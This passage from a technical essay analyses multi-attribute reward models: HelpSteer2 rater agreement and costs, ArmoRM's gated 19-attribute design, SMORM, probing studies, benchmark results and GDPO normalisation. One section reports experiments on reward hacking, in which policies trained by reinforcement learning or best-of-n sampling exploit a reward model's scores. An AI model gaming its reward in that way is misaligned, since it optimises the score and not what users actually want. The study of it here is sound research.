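| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 |

Some of the improvement in agreement probably reflects better rating. For example, NVIDIA clarified whether a coherence score should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. But some comes from selection, because keeping the three closest raters out of five increases agreement even if nobody rates better.

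This effect is clearest in the last filter, which removed samples only for disagreement about helpfulness. Agreement on helpfulness rose by 0.085, while agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by about 0.01. Besides wasting ratings, this kind of filtering removes real disagreement when raters differ because of individual preferences, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may happen.

Coherence had the lowest agreement at the start, but this doesn't mean that raters were especially confused about it. Roughly speaking,

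$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between two raters of the same answer}}{\text{average squared gap between ratings paired at random}}$$

Most answers were coherent, so scores bunched near the top of the scale, and even ratings of two unrelated answers were usually close. This makes the denominator small, so ordinary differences between raters lower kappa a lot.

The spread of the scores gives an estimate of the size of the effect. The standard deviation was 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.65 for coherence, and the denominator is about twice the square of the standard deviation. With the final kappas, this implies a typical gap between raters of about 0.8 points on helpfulness and 0.7 on coherence. If the published scores are averages of three raters, both gaps are about 0.9. Either way, raters agreed about as closely on coherence as on helpfulness, but the answers differed much less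 in coherence.

### How many raters each attribute needs

Averaging several raters can compensate for low agreement. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result from psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average of $n$ raters:

$$R_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reliability of one rater. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, as opposed to raters' errors. Solving for the number of raters gives

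$$n = \frac{R_n(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-R_n)}$$

For a target of 0.8, this simplifies to $n = 4(1-\rho)/\rho$. The starting agreement on helpfulness was 0.465, so $n = 4 \times 0.535 / 0.465 = 4.6$, which rounds up to 5 raters. For coherence it was 0.169, so $n = 4 \times 0.831 / 0.169 = 19.7$, which rounds up to 20 raters.

| Attribute | Raters needed at the starting agreement | Raters needed after improvements |
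|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5 | 2 |
| Correctness | 5 | 2 |
| Coherence | 20 | 7 |
| Complexity | 10 | 6 |
| Verbosity | 8 | 4 |
| **Total ratings per answer** | **48** | **21** |

These numbers are approximate because they rest on the assumptions that kappa measures the reliability of a single rater and that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. The right-hand column is also somewhat optimistic, since part of the improvement came from discarding raters who disagreed.

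Suppose a project can collect 24,000 ratings and wants two answers per prompt. At the annotators' initial level of agreement, it could score helpfulness reliably on 2,400 prompts, but all five attributes on only 250. Coherence would take 42% of the ratings for all five, and dropping it would raise the number of prompts to 428. With the improved agreement, the project could score all five attributes on 571 prompts, so clearer guidelines and better checks can add more prompts than dropping an attribute.

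Some projects can use labels with a reliability below 0.8. A reward model learns from thousands of answers, so errors in individual scores partly cancel out, and labelling more answers with fewer raters each may be a better use of the budget. High reliability matters more in a test set, where a developer wants to know whether the reward model scored a particular answer correctly. Still, Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that agreement between raters was crucial for training too, so they moved from one rater to at least three.

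Including more incoherent answers may make coherence cheaper to measure. If the real differences in coherence were twice as large and raters' errors stayed the same, the reliability of one rater would rise from 0.169 to about 0.45, and the project would need 5 raters instead of 20. But the reward model would then mostly learn about faults that strong models rarely make.

### What another score adds

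Agreement affects the price of a score. What it adds depends partly on how much it overlaps with scores the developer already has.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Correctness was almost a repeat of helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The two scores had a correlation of 0.943, so a straight-line prediction from correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Raters' errors probably overlapped as well. Three raters at the final level of agreement give each score a reliability of roughly 0.92, and if the errors were independent, the correlation couldn't be above about 0.92. A rater who liked an answer may have scored it generously on both attributes.

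If the budget is tight, it makes sense to collect both helpfulness and correctness scores on a sample of answers and only one of the two on the rest. The sample is useful because policy training may produce more answers on which the two scores differ. The guidelines include a harmless example of such a difference. When a prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, the answer "No" gets 4 for both attributes, but a full sentence with the same meaning gets 4 for correctness and only 3 for helpfulness.

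Coherence was poor value to label on these answers because it was expensive to score reliably and there was little variation to learn from. It had been more useful a year earlier, when the average score was 3.30 instead of 3.64 and the correlation with helpfulness was higher. Labelling an attribute can become less worthwhile as models improve, so developers should reassess it with each new generation of answers.

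Even in the original HelpSteer, coherence added little to correctness as a predictor of helpfulness. Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness).

Complexity and verbosity overlap very little with helpfulness, so they provide information about style that the other scores lack. A lawyer and a ten-year-old may want very different levels of complexity, and there's no reason to expect one level to be the most helpful for everyone. Developers can use these scores to control style, or to keep a reward model from scoring responses higher just for being longer, but could skip them if they only want to predict average helpfulness.

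A computer can count the characters in an answer for almost nothing, but the count can't fully replace the verbosity score. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, two answers of the same length can get different scores if one prompt calls for more detail than the other.

To choose answers for one training method, NVIDIA combined three of these scores, with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. When it tested the same reward model on RewardBench, it kept those weights and added 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Verbosity was therefore useful despite its near-zero correlation with helpfulness. But the team chose the weights by searching for the best results on RewardBench, so they are weak evidence about what users value.

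### How the data needed grows with the number of objectives

In research on learning with several objectives, findings on how much data each additional objective requires vary widely, depending largely on what can be learned from a single observation.

Drago, Bianconi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that sees only comparisons. A person looks at two behaviours and says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. The learner then tries to recover $d$ separate objectives. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error is at most

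$$C\, d^{3/2}\, k \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $k$ is the number of features that describe a behaviour, and $C$ covers logarithmic factors and the limits on the size of the features and their weights. The error is the KL divergence between the person's true probabilities of giving each label and the learned ones.

To keep this bound the same as $d$ grows, $N$ must grow in proportion to $d^3$. Going from two objectives to four would therefore take eight times as many comparisons. Because this is an upper bound, eight times as many are enough, but fewer might be too.

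The proof assumes that each objective is a weighted sum of known features, that the comparisons are independent, and that people label them according to the paper's model. It also assumes that the learner finds the best fit to the data, which is hard because training can get stuck at a worse one. In that case the bound has an extra term that is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable" and that more data doesn't remove.

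With three or more objectives, a learner can recover their sum from comparisons but can't identify each one, even with unlimited comparisons. This is because the labels in the model depend only on the average of the differences between two behaviours and on how much those differences vary across objectives. For example, if one behaviour is ahead by 2 points on one objective and behind by 1 on two others, the label probabilities are the same as if it were ahead by 1.73 on one, behind by 1.73 on another and level on the third. Asking raters to score named attributes avoids this problem, which is a good reason to collect some separate scores even when they are expensive.

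Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, reach a more encouraging conclusion for a different task, finding the best of several options by repeatedly sampling noisy scores. Suppose option A beats option B by the same amount on each of four equally weighted attributes. If every sample reveals all four scores, the learner needs about a quarter as many samples as it would with one attribute, because the errors partly cancel. If A is ahead on two attributes and behind by the same amount on the other two, the options are tied, so more samples won't separate them.

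These results assume that errors are normally distributed and independent across attributes, and that the learner already knows how to combine the scores. The overlap between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 suggests that one rater's errors aren't independent, so a second score from the same person may cancel out less error than the theory predicts. Also, if each sample provides only one score, the learner may need up to four times as many samples in this example, which can eliminate the gain.

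Xue and colleagues also built test problems from GPT-4's ratings of language models on five criteria. For most pairs of models, using a weighted sum of the criteria took more samples than using only the criterion on which the models differed most. The large gains therefore seem to require differences that line up unusually well.

Growth can also be much slower than in either of these cases. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) proves a lower bound that rises only with the logarithm of the number of objectives. But its learner already knows every reward function and uses a simulator only to learn the effects of its actions, so one sample can help with all the objectives at once. Human raters are needed to provide the reward information that this learner already has. One version of the theorem also requires at least $2^{128}$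 objectives, far more than raters could score.

### Money, time and careful labels

NVIDIA doesn't say what it paid for HelpSteer2. Scale AI set raters' pay according to the project, the skills it required and local living costs, so there is no single price per label. As an illustration, if reading and scoring an answer took five minutes and cost NVIDIA $30 an hour, the estimated 128,000 readings would take about 10,700 hours and cost $320,000, or $15 for each answer kept and $3 for each published score. The reviews would add to this. Training the 70-billion-parameter reward model took the equivalent of only 64 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips.

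The average of $3 is a poor estimate of what one more attribute costs. If a rater spends three of the five minutes reading, each score takes 24 seconds, and removing one question saves only 8% of the time. Adding a rater costs far more because each one has to read the answer again. Five raters would take 25 minutes in total to score all the attributes, and 15 more, hired just to make the coherence score reliable, would take another 51 minutes. So it can make sense to ask each rater several questions, but not to keep hiring raters until the noisiest attribute is as reliable as the others.

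There is also evidence that the quality of labels matters more than their quantity. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered millions of public preference pairs, each with a single overall verdict. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial reward model, but performance kept rising when they added pairs that had passed their checks. In the final training run of an early version, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.8% of the data, about 290,000 pairs, beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

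In a smaller experiment, filtering the pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. The result for language models may be out of date, since today's models are much stronger than those available in 2025.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much help the human raters needed. The starting reward model averaged 71.0. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. Labels from raters who also saw notes on the task, the qualities a user would want, and how to judge that prompt raised it to 72.1. When raters could also use search engines and language models to check facts and run code, the score reached 74.2.

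The first gain, 0.4 points, may be noise, because the three sets of pairs had produced reward models that differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain is much too large to explain that way. But raters who look things up need more time for each pair, and the experiment didn't give each group the same number of hours. It therefore supports paying for more careful labels, but it doesn't show how many quick labels a developer should give up to get them.

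## ArmoRM and its rivals: do separate scores make a better reward model?

NVIDIA needed hundreds of thousands of ratings to give every answer five scores, and two of the five, helpfulness and correctness, nearly duplicated each other. Collecting such scores may be worthwhile if they help the finished reward model pick the better answer more often, make the model harder for a policy to exploit, or let developers see why an answer scored well.

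### How ArmoRM learns 19 attributes

ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, is a prominent attempt to use many attributes at once. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) present it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They pooled eight public datasets that together cover 19 attributes, and collected no new labels.

| Dataset | Rated answers | Attributes |
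|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One overall score |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| Three smaller datasets | 30,400 | Two more overall scores, and extra instruction-following scores |

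The team rescaled every rating from 0 to 1. They kept near-duplicate scores separate, such as the two for helpfulness, because different judges had followed different rubrics.

Pooling leaves most of the labels missing. An answer from HelpSteer has five of the 19, and one from BeaverTails has only one. The average is about 3.2, so 83% of the possible labels don't exist. ArmoRM's regression loss simply skips them:

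$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{19} m_k \big(w_k^\top f(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

Here $s_k$ is the rating on attribute $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if that rating exists and 0 if it doesn't. A language model turns the prompt and the answer into $f(x,y)$, a list of 4,096 numbers. For each attribute, the linear layer has a list of 4,096 weights, $w_k$, that turns $f(x,y)$ into a predicted score.

The underlying language model, FsfairX, was already a reward model. Four of ArmoRM's five authors had helped train it on preference pairs to give a single score. Wang and colleagues froze it and trained only the linear layer. This took very little computing power, because they could calculate $f(x,y)$ once for each answer, save it, and fit the weights on a CPU.

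Freezing $f$ also prevents the attributes from affecting each other, because the loss splits into 19 separate regressions. A million more honesty ratings would not change the helpfulness score. ArmoRM's scores can reflect only distinctions already present in the single-score model's features.

### Attribute labels written by GPT-4

UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, provides 41% of ArmoRM's rated answers. GPT-4 scored each answer against a written rubric for each attribute. Asking a model for five scores costs little more than asking it for one, which changes how many attributes a budget can cover. HelpSteer, which used human raters, provides only 6%.

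The quality of the labels is limited by the model that writes them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 picked the right answer on 86.0% of RewardBench and tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

More labels from GPT-4 can make up for this, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues trained attribute models on UltraFeedback's 240,000 GPT-4-rated answers and on HelpSteer2's roughly 20,000 human-rated ones. The human labels gave the higher RewardBench score with a 2-billion-parameter base model (55.8 against 50.6), but the GPT-4 labels did with a 7-billion-parameter one (76.3 against 66.0).

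### How the prompt sets the weights

ArmoRM still has to turn 19 scores into one. A fixed weighted sum would give safety the same weight in an algebra problem as in a request for medical advice, so ArmoRM chooses new weights for each prompt. A small network called the gate reads the frozen model's numbers for the prompt alone and outputs 19 values $z_k$. A softmax function turns these into positive weights that add up to 1:

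$$g_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Before merging the scores, ArmoRM corrects them for verbosity. Most of the attribute scores rose with HelpSteer's verbosity score. Since the gate can't use negative weights, it had no way to cancel this preference for long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each score with

$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{verb}$$

and chose $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score had zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. If the two scores are equally spread out and have an ordinary correlation of 0.5, then $\lambda_k$ is 0.5. (ArmoRM uses rank correlation, so its values differ somewhat.) The correction is the same for every prompt, so it also takes points off when the user needs a long answer.

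The final reward is $\sum_k g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)$. Suppose there are only two attributes to merge, helpfulness and safety, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. In the antibiotics example, answer A names a dose and answer B declines to.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Helpfulness after the correction | 0.50 | 0.40 |
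| Safety | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Say the gate outputs 0 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety on this prompt. Since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{1.5} = 4.48$, the weights are 0.18 and 0.82. A gets 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.25, and B gets 0.81.

Suppose another user wants a villain's speech for a play, and a menacing speech gets the same scores as A while a tame one gets the same scores as B. If the gate outputs 2 and −1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the menacing speech gets the higher overall score, 0.49 to 0.42.

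The team trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on about a million preference pairs, keeping everything else frozen. Gaps between merged scores are small, so the team multiplied them by an adjustable number that started at 100. For a gap of 0.06, multiplying by 100 raises the predicted chance that raters choose the higher-scoring answer from 51.5% to 99.8%.

The gate learns whichever weights best predict the labels, with no built-in rule that safety matters in medical questions. It therefore also learns any biases of the people or models that produced the labels. Its weights are harder to interpret than they look, because a weight of zero doesn't prove that an attribute is unimportant. If ArmoRM's two helpfulness scores always agreed, for example, weights of 0.4 and 0 would give the same result as 0.2 and 0.2.

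### What ArmoRM's lead in 2024 showed

RewardBench has 2,985 test items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. In mid-2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network scored 83.6. GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, scored 84.2, and an NVIDIA reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of ArmoRM's gain over the Bradley-Terry model came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3%, and from difficult chat prompts, where it rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%.

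Wang and colleagues credit the 19 attributes for the gain, but it could also come from the gate, the additional data or some mixture of the three. The gate learned from a million preference pairs, including 80,000 from a dataset about mathematical reasoning. The team did not compare ArmoRM with a single-score model trained further on those pairs, or with a version that had fixed weights.

### Helpfulness alone against all five attributes

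NVIDIA ran a better-controlled comparison a few months later. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on the same HelpSteer2 answers with the same kind of loss. One learned to predict all five attributes and the other only helpfulness.

| RewardBench category | Helpfulness only | All five attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 | 95.0 |
| Difficult chat | 84.2 | 85.5 |
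| Safety | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Reasoning | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| **Overall** | **93.0** | **92.4** |

Wang and colleagues give practical reasons for preferring the simpler model. Its single objective has no others to conflict with, and nobody has to choose weights for five scores. They didn't test whether conflict or poor weights caused the difference.

The difference is also too small to say that the extra attributes did harm. It is roughly 18 test items out of 2,985, and a score of 93% on that many items has a standard error of about 0.5 points from sampling alone. I would call it a tie, which still counts against adding four extra scores to improve accuracy.

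A tie on RewardBench is unsurprising, since correctness and helpfulness scores were very strongly correlated in HelpSteer2. Each RewardBench item has one overall winner, so a model gets no credit for scoring tone or calibration accurately. The benchmark also doesn't test what happens when a developer changes the attribute weights for a different product, or when a policy trains against the scores for a long time.

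Adding comparisons between answers as a second label for overall quality helped more than adding the four extra attributes. NVIDIA's raters had also compared the two answers to each prompt and recorded how much better one was. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues continued training the helpfulness-only model on these comparisons, giving strong preferences more weight in the loss, and its score rose from 93.0 to 93.7. They then scaled up the change this extra training had made to the model's parameters, using a search to choose the factor, and the score rose to 94.1.

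The raters also explained their choices in writing, and these explanations might replace attribute scores. Models that learned to write an explanation before giving a verdict scored 88.1 at best with full explanations, while a model that learned only the verdict in the same format scored 90.0. The training set had only 6,600 tasks, so a larger or more structured set of explanations might work better.

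### What NVIDIA collected next

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, has no attribute scores. For each of its 40,476 samples, three to five raters chose between two answers, said how strong their preference was, and justified it in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and 54% of the samples cover science, programming or languages other than English. Raters of those samples needed a relevant degree, work experience or fluency in the language.

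Wang and colleagues tested the resulting models on two newer benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a version that contains a small deliberate error, and varies the length and formatting of both. JudgeBench tests whether a model can pick the correct answer from two answers to a hard question. With the same 70-billion-parameter base model, the best models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench, compared with 77.3 and 68.6 for one trained on the earlier HelpSteer2 comparisons.

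Those two best scores belong to different models, which differ in how much the length of an answer affects their choices. A model trained on the English samples preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual samples, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A model trained on all the data scored 78.5 on RM-Bench and 68.9 on JudgeBench, worse than the best specialised model on each.

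The same problem appears in programming. NVIDIA asked raters to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A model trained only on these samples scored 54.8 on JudgeBench's programming questions, where only correctness counts and guessing would score 50. A separate correctness score would have let a developer choose which standard to apply. Nobody collected such a score, so it is unclear whether it would also have raised the 54.8.

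### Two heads on one network

Zhang and colleagues train a model called SMORM on both preference pairs and attribute ratings. Two small output layers, or heads, share one language model. One head learns from the preference pairs and produces a single score, while the other learns from the ratings and produces attribute scores. The training objective adds the Bradley-Terry loss for the first head to the regression loss for the second. Unlike ArmoRM's frozen network, the shared language model changes during training, so each kind of label can affect both heads.

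The team tested whether attribute labels make reward hacking harder. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs, and took HelpSteer2 ratings only for answers that also appeared in those pairs, so SMORM had extra labels but no extra answers. They then used the reward models on prompts from a different collection, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes up to 405 answers and the reward model picks one. A larger reward model, trained on the collection that supplied the test prompts, stood in for human judgement.

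Zhang and colleagues report that several rival methods failed in at least one of the two tests, where the larger model's scores fell as optimisation continued. One of these methods had separate heads for quality and length, so correcting for length alone wasn't enough. SMORM's single-score head and the average of its two heads both beat all the rivals. The single-score head did about as well as the average, so attribute labels can improve a reward model even if developers ignore the attribute scores afterwards.

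Training two separate models and averaging their scores worked less well. This pair resisted reward hacking better than the published rivals in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-$n$ sampling it did worse than the ordinary single-score model alone. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model, whose errors directly affect the average.

Sharing a network made the attribute head much stronger. With a 7-billion-parameter base, 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2, its RewardBench score was 79.9, up from 66.0 when it was trained alone. In another comparison, an 8-billion-parameter SMORM matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 on an average that leaves out one category of the original benchmark. SMORM was trained on about 20,000 rated answers and 80,000 pairs, while ArmoRM used 585,400 rated answers and roughly a million pairs. Preference pairs can evidently replace many attribute ratings.

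The robustness result warrants caution. The stand-in for human judgement was itself a single-score reward model. When the team repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter base, the ordinary reward model no longer showed clear reward hacking, although SMORM kept its lead. None of the rivals received the HelpSteer2 ratings reduced to one overall score. NVIDIA's combination of helpfulness ratings with comparisons also improved accuracy, so some of SMORM's advantage may come from having two kinds of label rather than several attributes.

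### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the single-score head does so well. If $r_s$ is the single score and $r_m$ is the average of the attribute scores, then for every answer

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants that are not negative. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, an answer with a single score of 2 must have an average attribute score of at least 0.8. A higher single score guarantees a higher minimum.

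The key assumption is that the features distinguishing chosen answers from rejected ones correlate positively, on the whole, with attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable because raters usually choose answers with better attributes. It is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness, but doubtful for helpfulness and harmlessness on red-team prompts.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average. An answer can meet the minimum of 0.8 by being warm and fluent while scoring zero for safety. A higher minimum doesn't ensure a higher actual average. The theorem also assumes that the network's features are bounded, and for bounded features some value of $\varepsilon$ always makes the inequality true. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how small $\varepsilon$ is, which has to be measured for each model.

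### Single, sequential and parallel heads

The largest advantage for separate heads comes from a 2026 experiment on models that read both images and text. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, had GPT-4o score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose weights for the two according to the question. They then trained three reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter base:

- **Single:** one head predicts the weighted score directly.
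- **Sequential:** two heads learn the attribute scores, the team freezes them, and a small network learns to merge their outputs.
- **Parallel:** heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score all train together.

On pairs whose weighted scores differed by at least 2 points, the single model picked the better answer 79.1% of the time, the sequential one 85.5% and the parallel one 96.3%. Repeated runs varied by less than a percentage point.

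The choice of attributes probably explains much of the difference between this 17-point gap and NVIDIA's near-tie. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, and here their weights changed with the question, so a single score hid a lot of useful information. HelpSteer2's attributes overlapped much more.

The experiment's design also favoured separate heads. GPT-4o's two scores and weights determined the correct answer on each test pair, and the parallel model had learned from the same kind of labels. Human preferences may not be a weighted sum of two attributes. The sequential model was also at a disadvantage because its merging network received only the two scores, while the correct weights depended on the question. ArmoRM also trains in stages, but its gate reads the prompt, so the sequential model's result is weak evidence about ArmoRM.

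Wen and colleagues also prove that parallel training always gives a lower error than the other two designs. The proof relies on related tasks providing extra information about the parameters they share. Such theorems apply when there is a great deal of data and the model can fit all the tasks, so they don't rule out interference in a real network, such as the competition for neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova found between helpfulness and harmlessness.

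### Attributes inside single-score models

ArmoRM's linear layer could predict attributes from a frozen single-score model, so that model must already have represented some of them. Huo, Wang and colleagues built the MRMBench benchmark to test this systematically in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025). They freeze a reward model and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict one attribute from the model's internal numbers. They build probes for harmlessness and HelpSteer's five attributes, with about 10,000 to 15,000 training examples for each.

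In the easier version, the probe sorts answers into two classes. On FsfairX, the model inside ArmoRM, the probe was right 83.2% of the time for harmlessness and 66.0% for helpfulness. The helpfulness result is modest. In the original data, 58% of answers are in the "helpful" class, so always choosing that class would score about 58% on a similar test set.

Some of the higher scores are even less informative. Five reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which is what would happen if their probes had put every answer in the same class. MRMBench is therefore good evidence that single-score models represent harmlessness, but weaker evidence that they represent the other attributes. No model ranked near the top on all six attributes.

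A probe also can't show whether the reward model uses the information the probe detects. A model might represent tone clearly but give it no weight in the final score. Huo and colleagues tested ten reward models and found correlations above 0.8 between probe accuracy and the quality of policies trained with each model. But the reward models differed in size and in how many preference pairs they were trained on, and more training data could improve probe accuracy and policy quality independently.

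They also used the attributes during reinforcement learning, discarding answers whose internal numbers were far from every typical pattern for the six attributes because they expected the reward to be less reliable for those answers. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons against the starting model, compared with 57.3% after ordinary training and 54.3% when the team discarded the same number of answers at random. The method required attribute labels for the probing data but no new reward model.

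*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares ArmoRM with a single-score model from the Skywork series. For each of four qualities, Nadaf listed the ten parts of each network that contributed most to the score. In the single-score model, the lists were nearly the same for every quality, with an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00, where 1 means identical. In ArmoRM, the overlap was 0.43 to 0.67. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's separate objectives. However, ArmoRM's underlying network was never trained on those objectives, so some of the difference may come from the two models having different base networks.

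The same study shows that breaking a score down into contributions from a model's parts does not yet explain the score. Nadaf swapped the activity of individual parts between a better and a worse answer to see which ones changed the score. In both models, the parts that appeared to contribute most were generally not the ones that changed the score most when swapped. The test used one pair of answers per quality, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

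### Reward-model evaluation since RewardBench

The RewardBench scores above date from 2024 and early 2025. By May 2025, the best models scored above 95%, and Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA considered the benchmark no longer relevant for comparing them. It also contained shortcuts, such as mathematics items in which the correct answers used a different format from the wrong ones. GPT-4 had judged some of the difficult chat items, which favoured reward models trained on its labels. That may have helped ArmoRM, because much of its data came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled.

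Researchers now test reward models on several harder benchmarks, and often by training a policy as well. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) compares models this way. It includes both ArmoRM and FsfairX, so readers can see what ArmoRM's added layers achieved.

| Benchmark | FsfairX (one score) | ArmoRM (19 attributes) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 66.5 |
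| PPE, human preferences | 63.1 | 60.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 61.1 | 61.4 |
| RMB | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| RM-Bench | 71.7 | 67.7 |
| JudgeBench | 56.6 | 53.2 |
| **Average** | **64.3** | **62.3** |

ArmoRM led by more than five points in 2024 but now trails by two. It still leads on RewardBench's successor, which suggests that its design or data suited that style of test. In reinforcement learning from the same starting policy, ArmoRM raised the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 59.4 to 71.5, while FsfairX raised it to 73.6.

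The attributes may not be the problem. Wang and colleagues kept the frozen FsfairX network and ArmoRM's attribute data, but replaced the linear layer with one that generates a range of plausible scores for each answer. They averaged these scores, with no gate to set the weights, and the model scored 66.2 on the same benchmarks and 74.8 on MT-Bench. A version trained on 273,000 ordinary preference pairs averaged 65.8 on the benchmarks. So the attribute data can support a better model than ArmoRM, but training on it works hardly any better than training on overall verdicts. The strongest model in the comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, averaged 76.9 and learned only from overall verdicts, though from far more of them.

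### When separate heads are worth having

Separate heads should improve accuracy most when attributes conflict and their importance depends on the prompt, as with appropriate refusal. A refusal head can learn what a good refusal looks like from the few prompts where refusing is a serious option, while a single-score model has to learn both that and how much refusal matters from the same prompts. Correctness and helpfulness rarely conflict in HelpSteer2, so a second head for them is unlikely to improve accuracy enough to justify the extra labels.

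The evidence suggests that a reward model is more robust when its heads are trained together and the network beneath them isn't frozen. Attaching a weak attribute model afterwards can make it less robust. Most of this evidence comes from small reward models, so a developer with a large one should test the finding by training a policy before paying for many more ratings.

Separate heads are useful even when they don't improve accuracy, because a developer can inspect each score. A head trained on ratings from 0 to 4 gives scores that can be interpreted on their own, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 2 for correctness. NVIDIA's best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, which can be interpreted only by comparison with scores for other answers to the same prompt. But an output labelled "honesty" is only a prediction of the honesty rating in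 the training data. Before relying on it, a developer needs test pairs that differ in honesty and are otherwise as similar as possible, including some in which the honest answer is shorter, colder or less confident.

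## GDPO: training one model on several rewards

Separate attribute scores must be combined into one number before a policy can learn from them. ArmoRM's gating network combines them inside the reward model. A developer can instead first compare the policy's answers on each attribute, then combine the results. Combining the scores first can erase differences between answers.

### Two answers and two tests

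Many developers train policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward of answer $j$, std is the standard deviation, and $A_j$ is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them and apply the formula to the total.

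In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that adding rewards together before normalising them can hide differences between answers. Suppose the policy writes two answers, and each can pass or fail two tests worth one point each. The first answer fails both. If the second passes one test, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. If the second passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages are the same.

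Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results. Passing one test still earns 0.707, because the answers tie on the other test and a tie adds nothing. Passing both now earns 1.414.

In larger groups, GDPO also gives more credit for passing a test that few answers passed. Here is a group of four:

| Answer | Test 1 | Test 2 | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO |
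|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | Fail | Pass | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | Fail | Pass | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | Fail | Fail | −1.50 | −1.37 |

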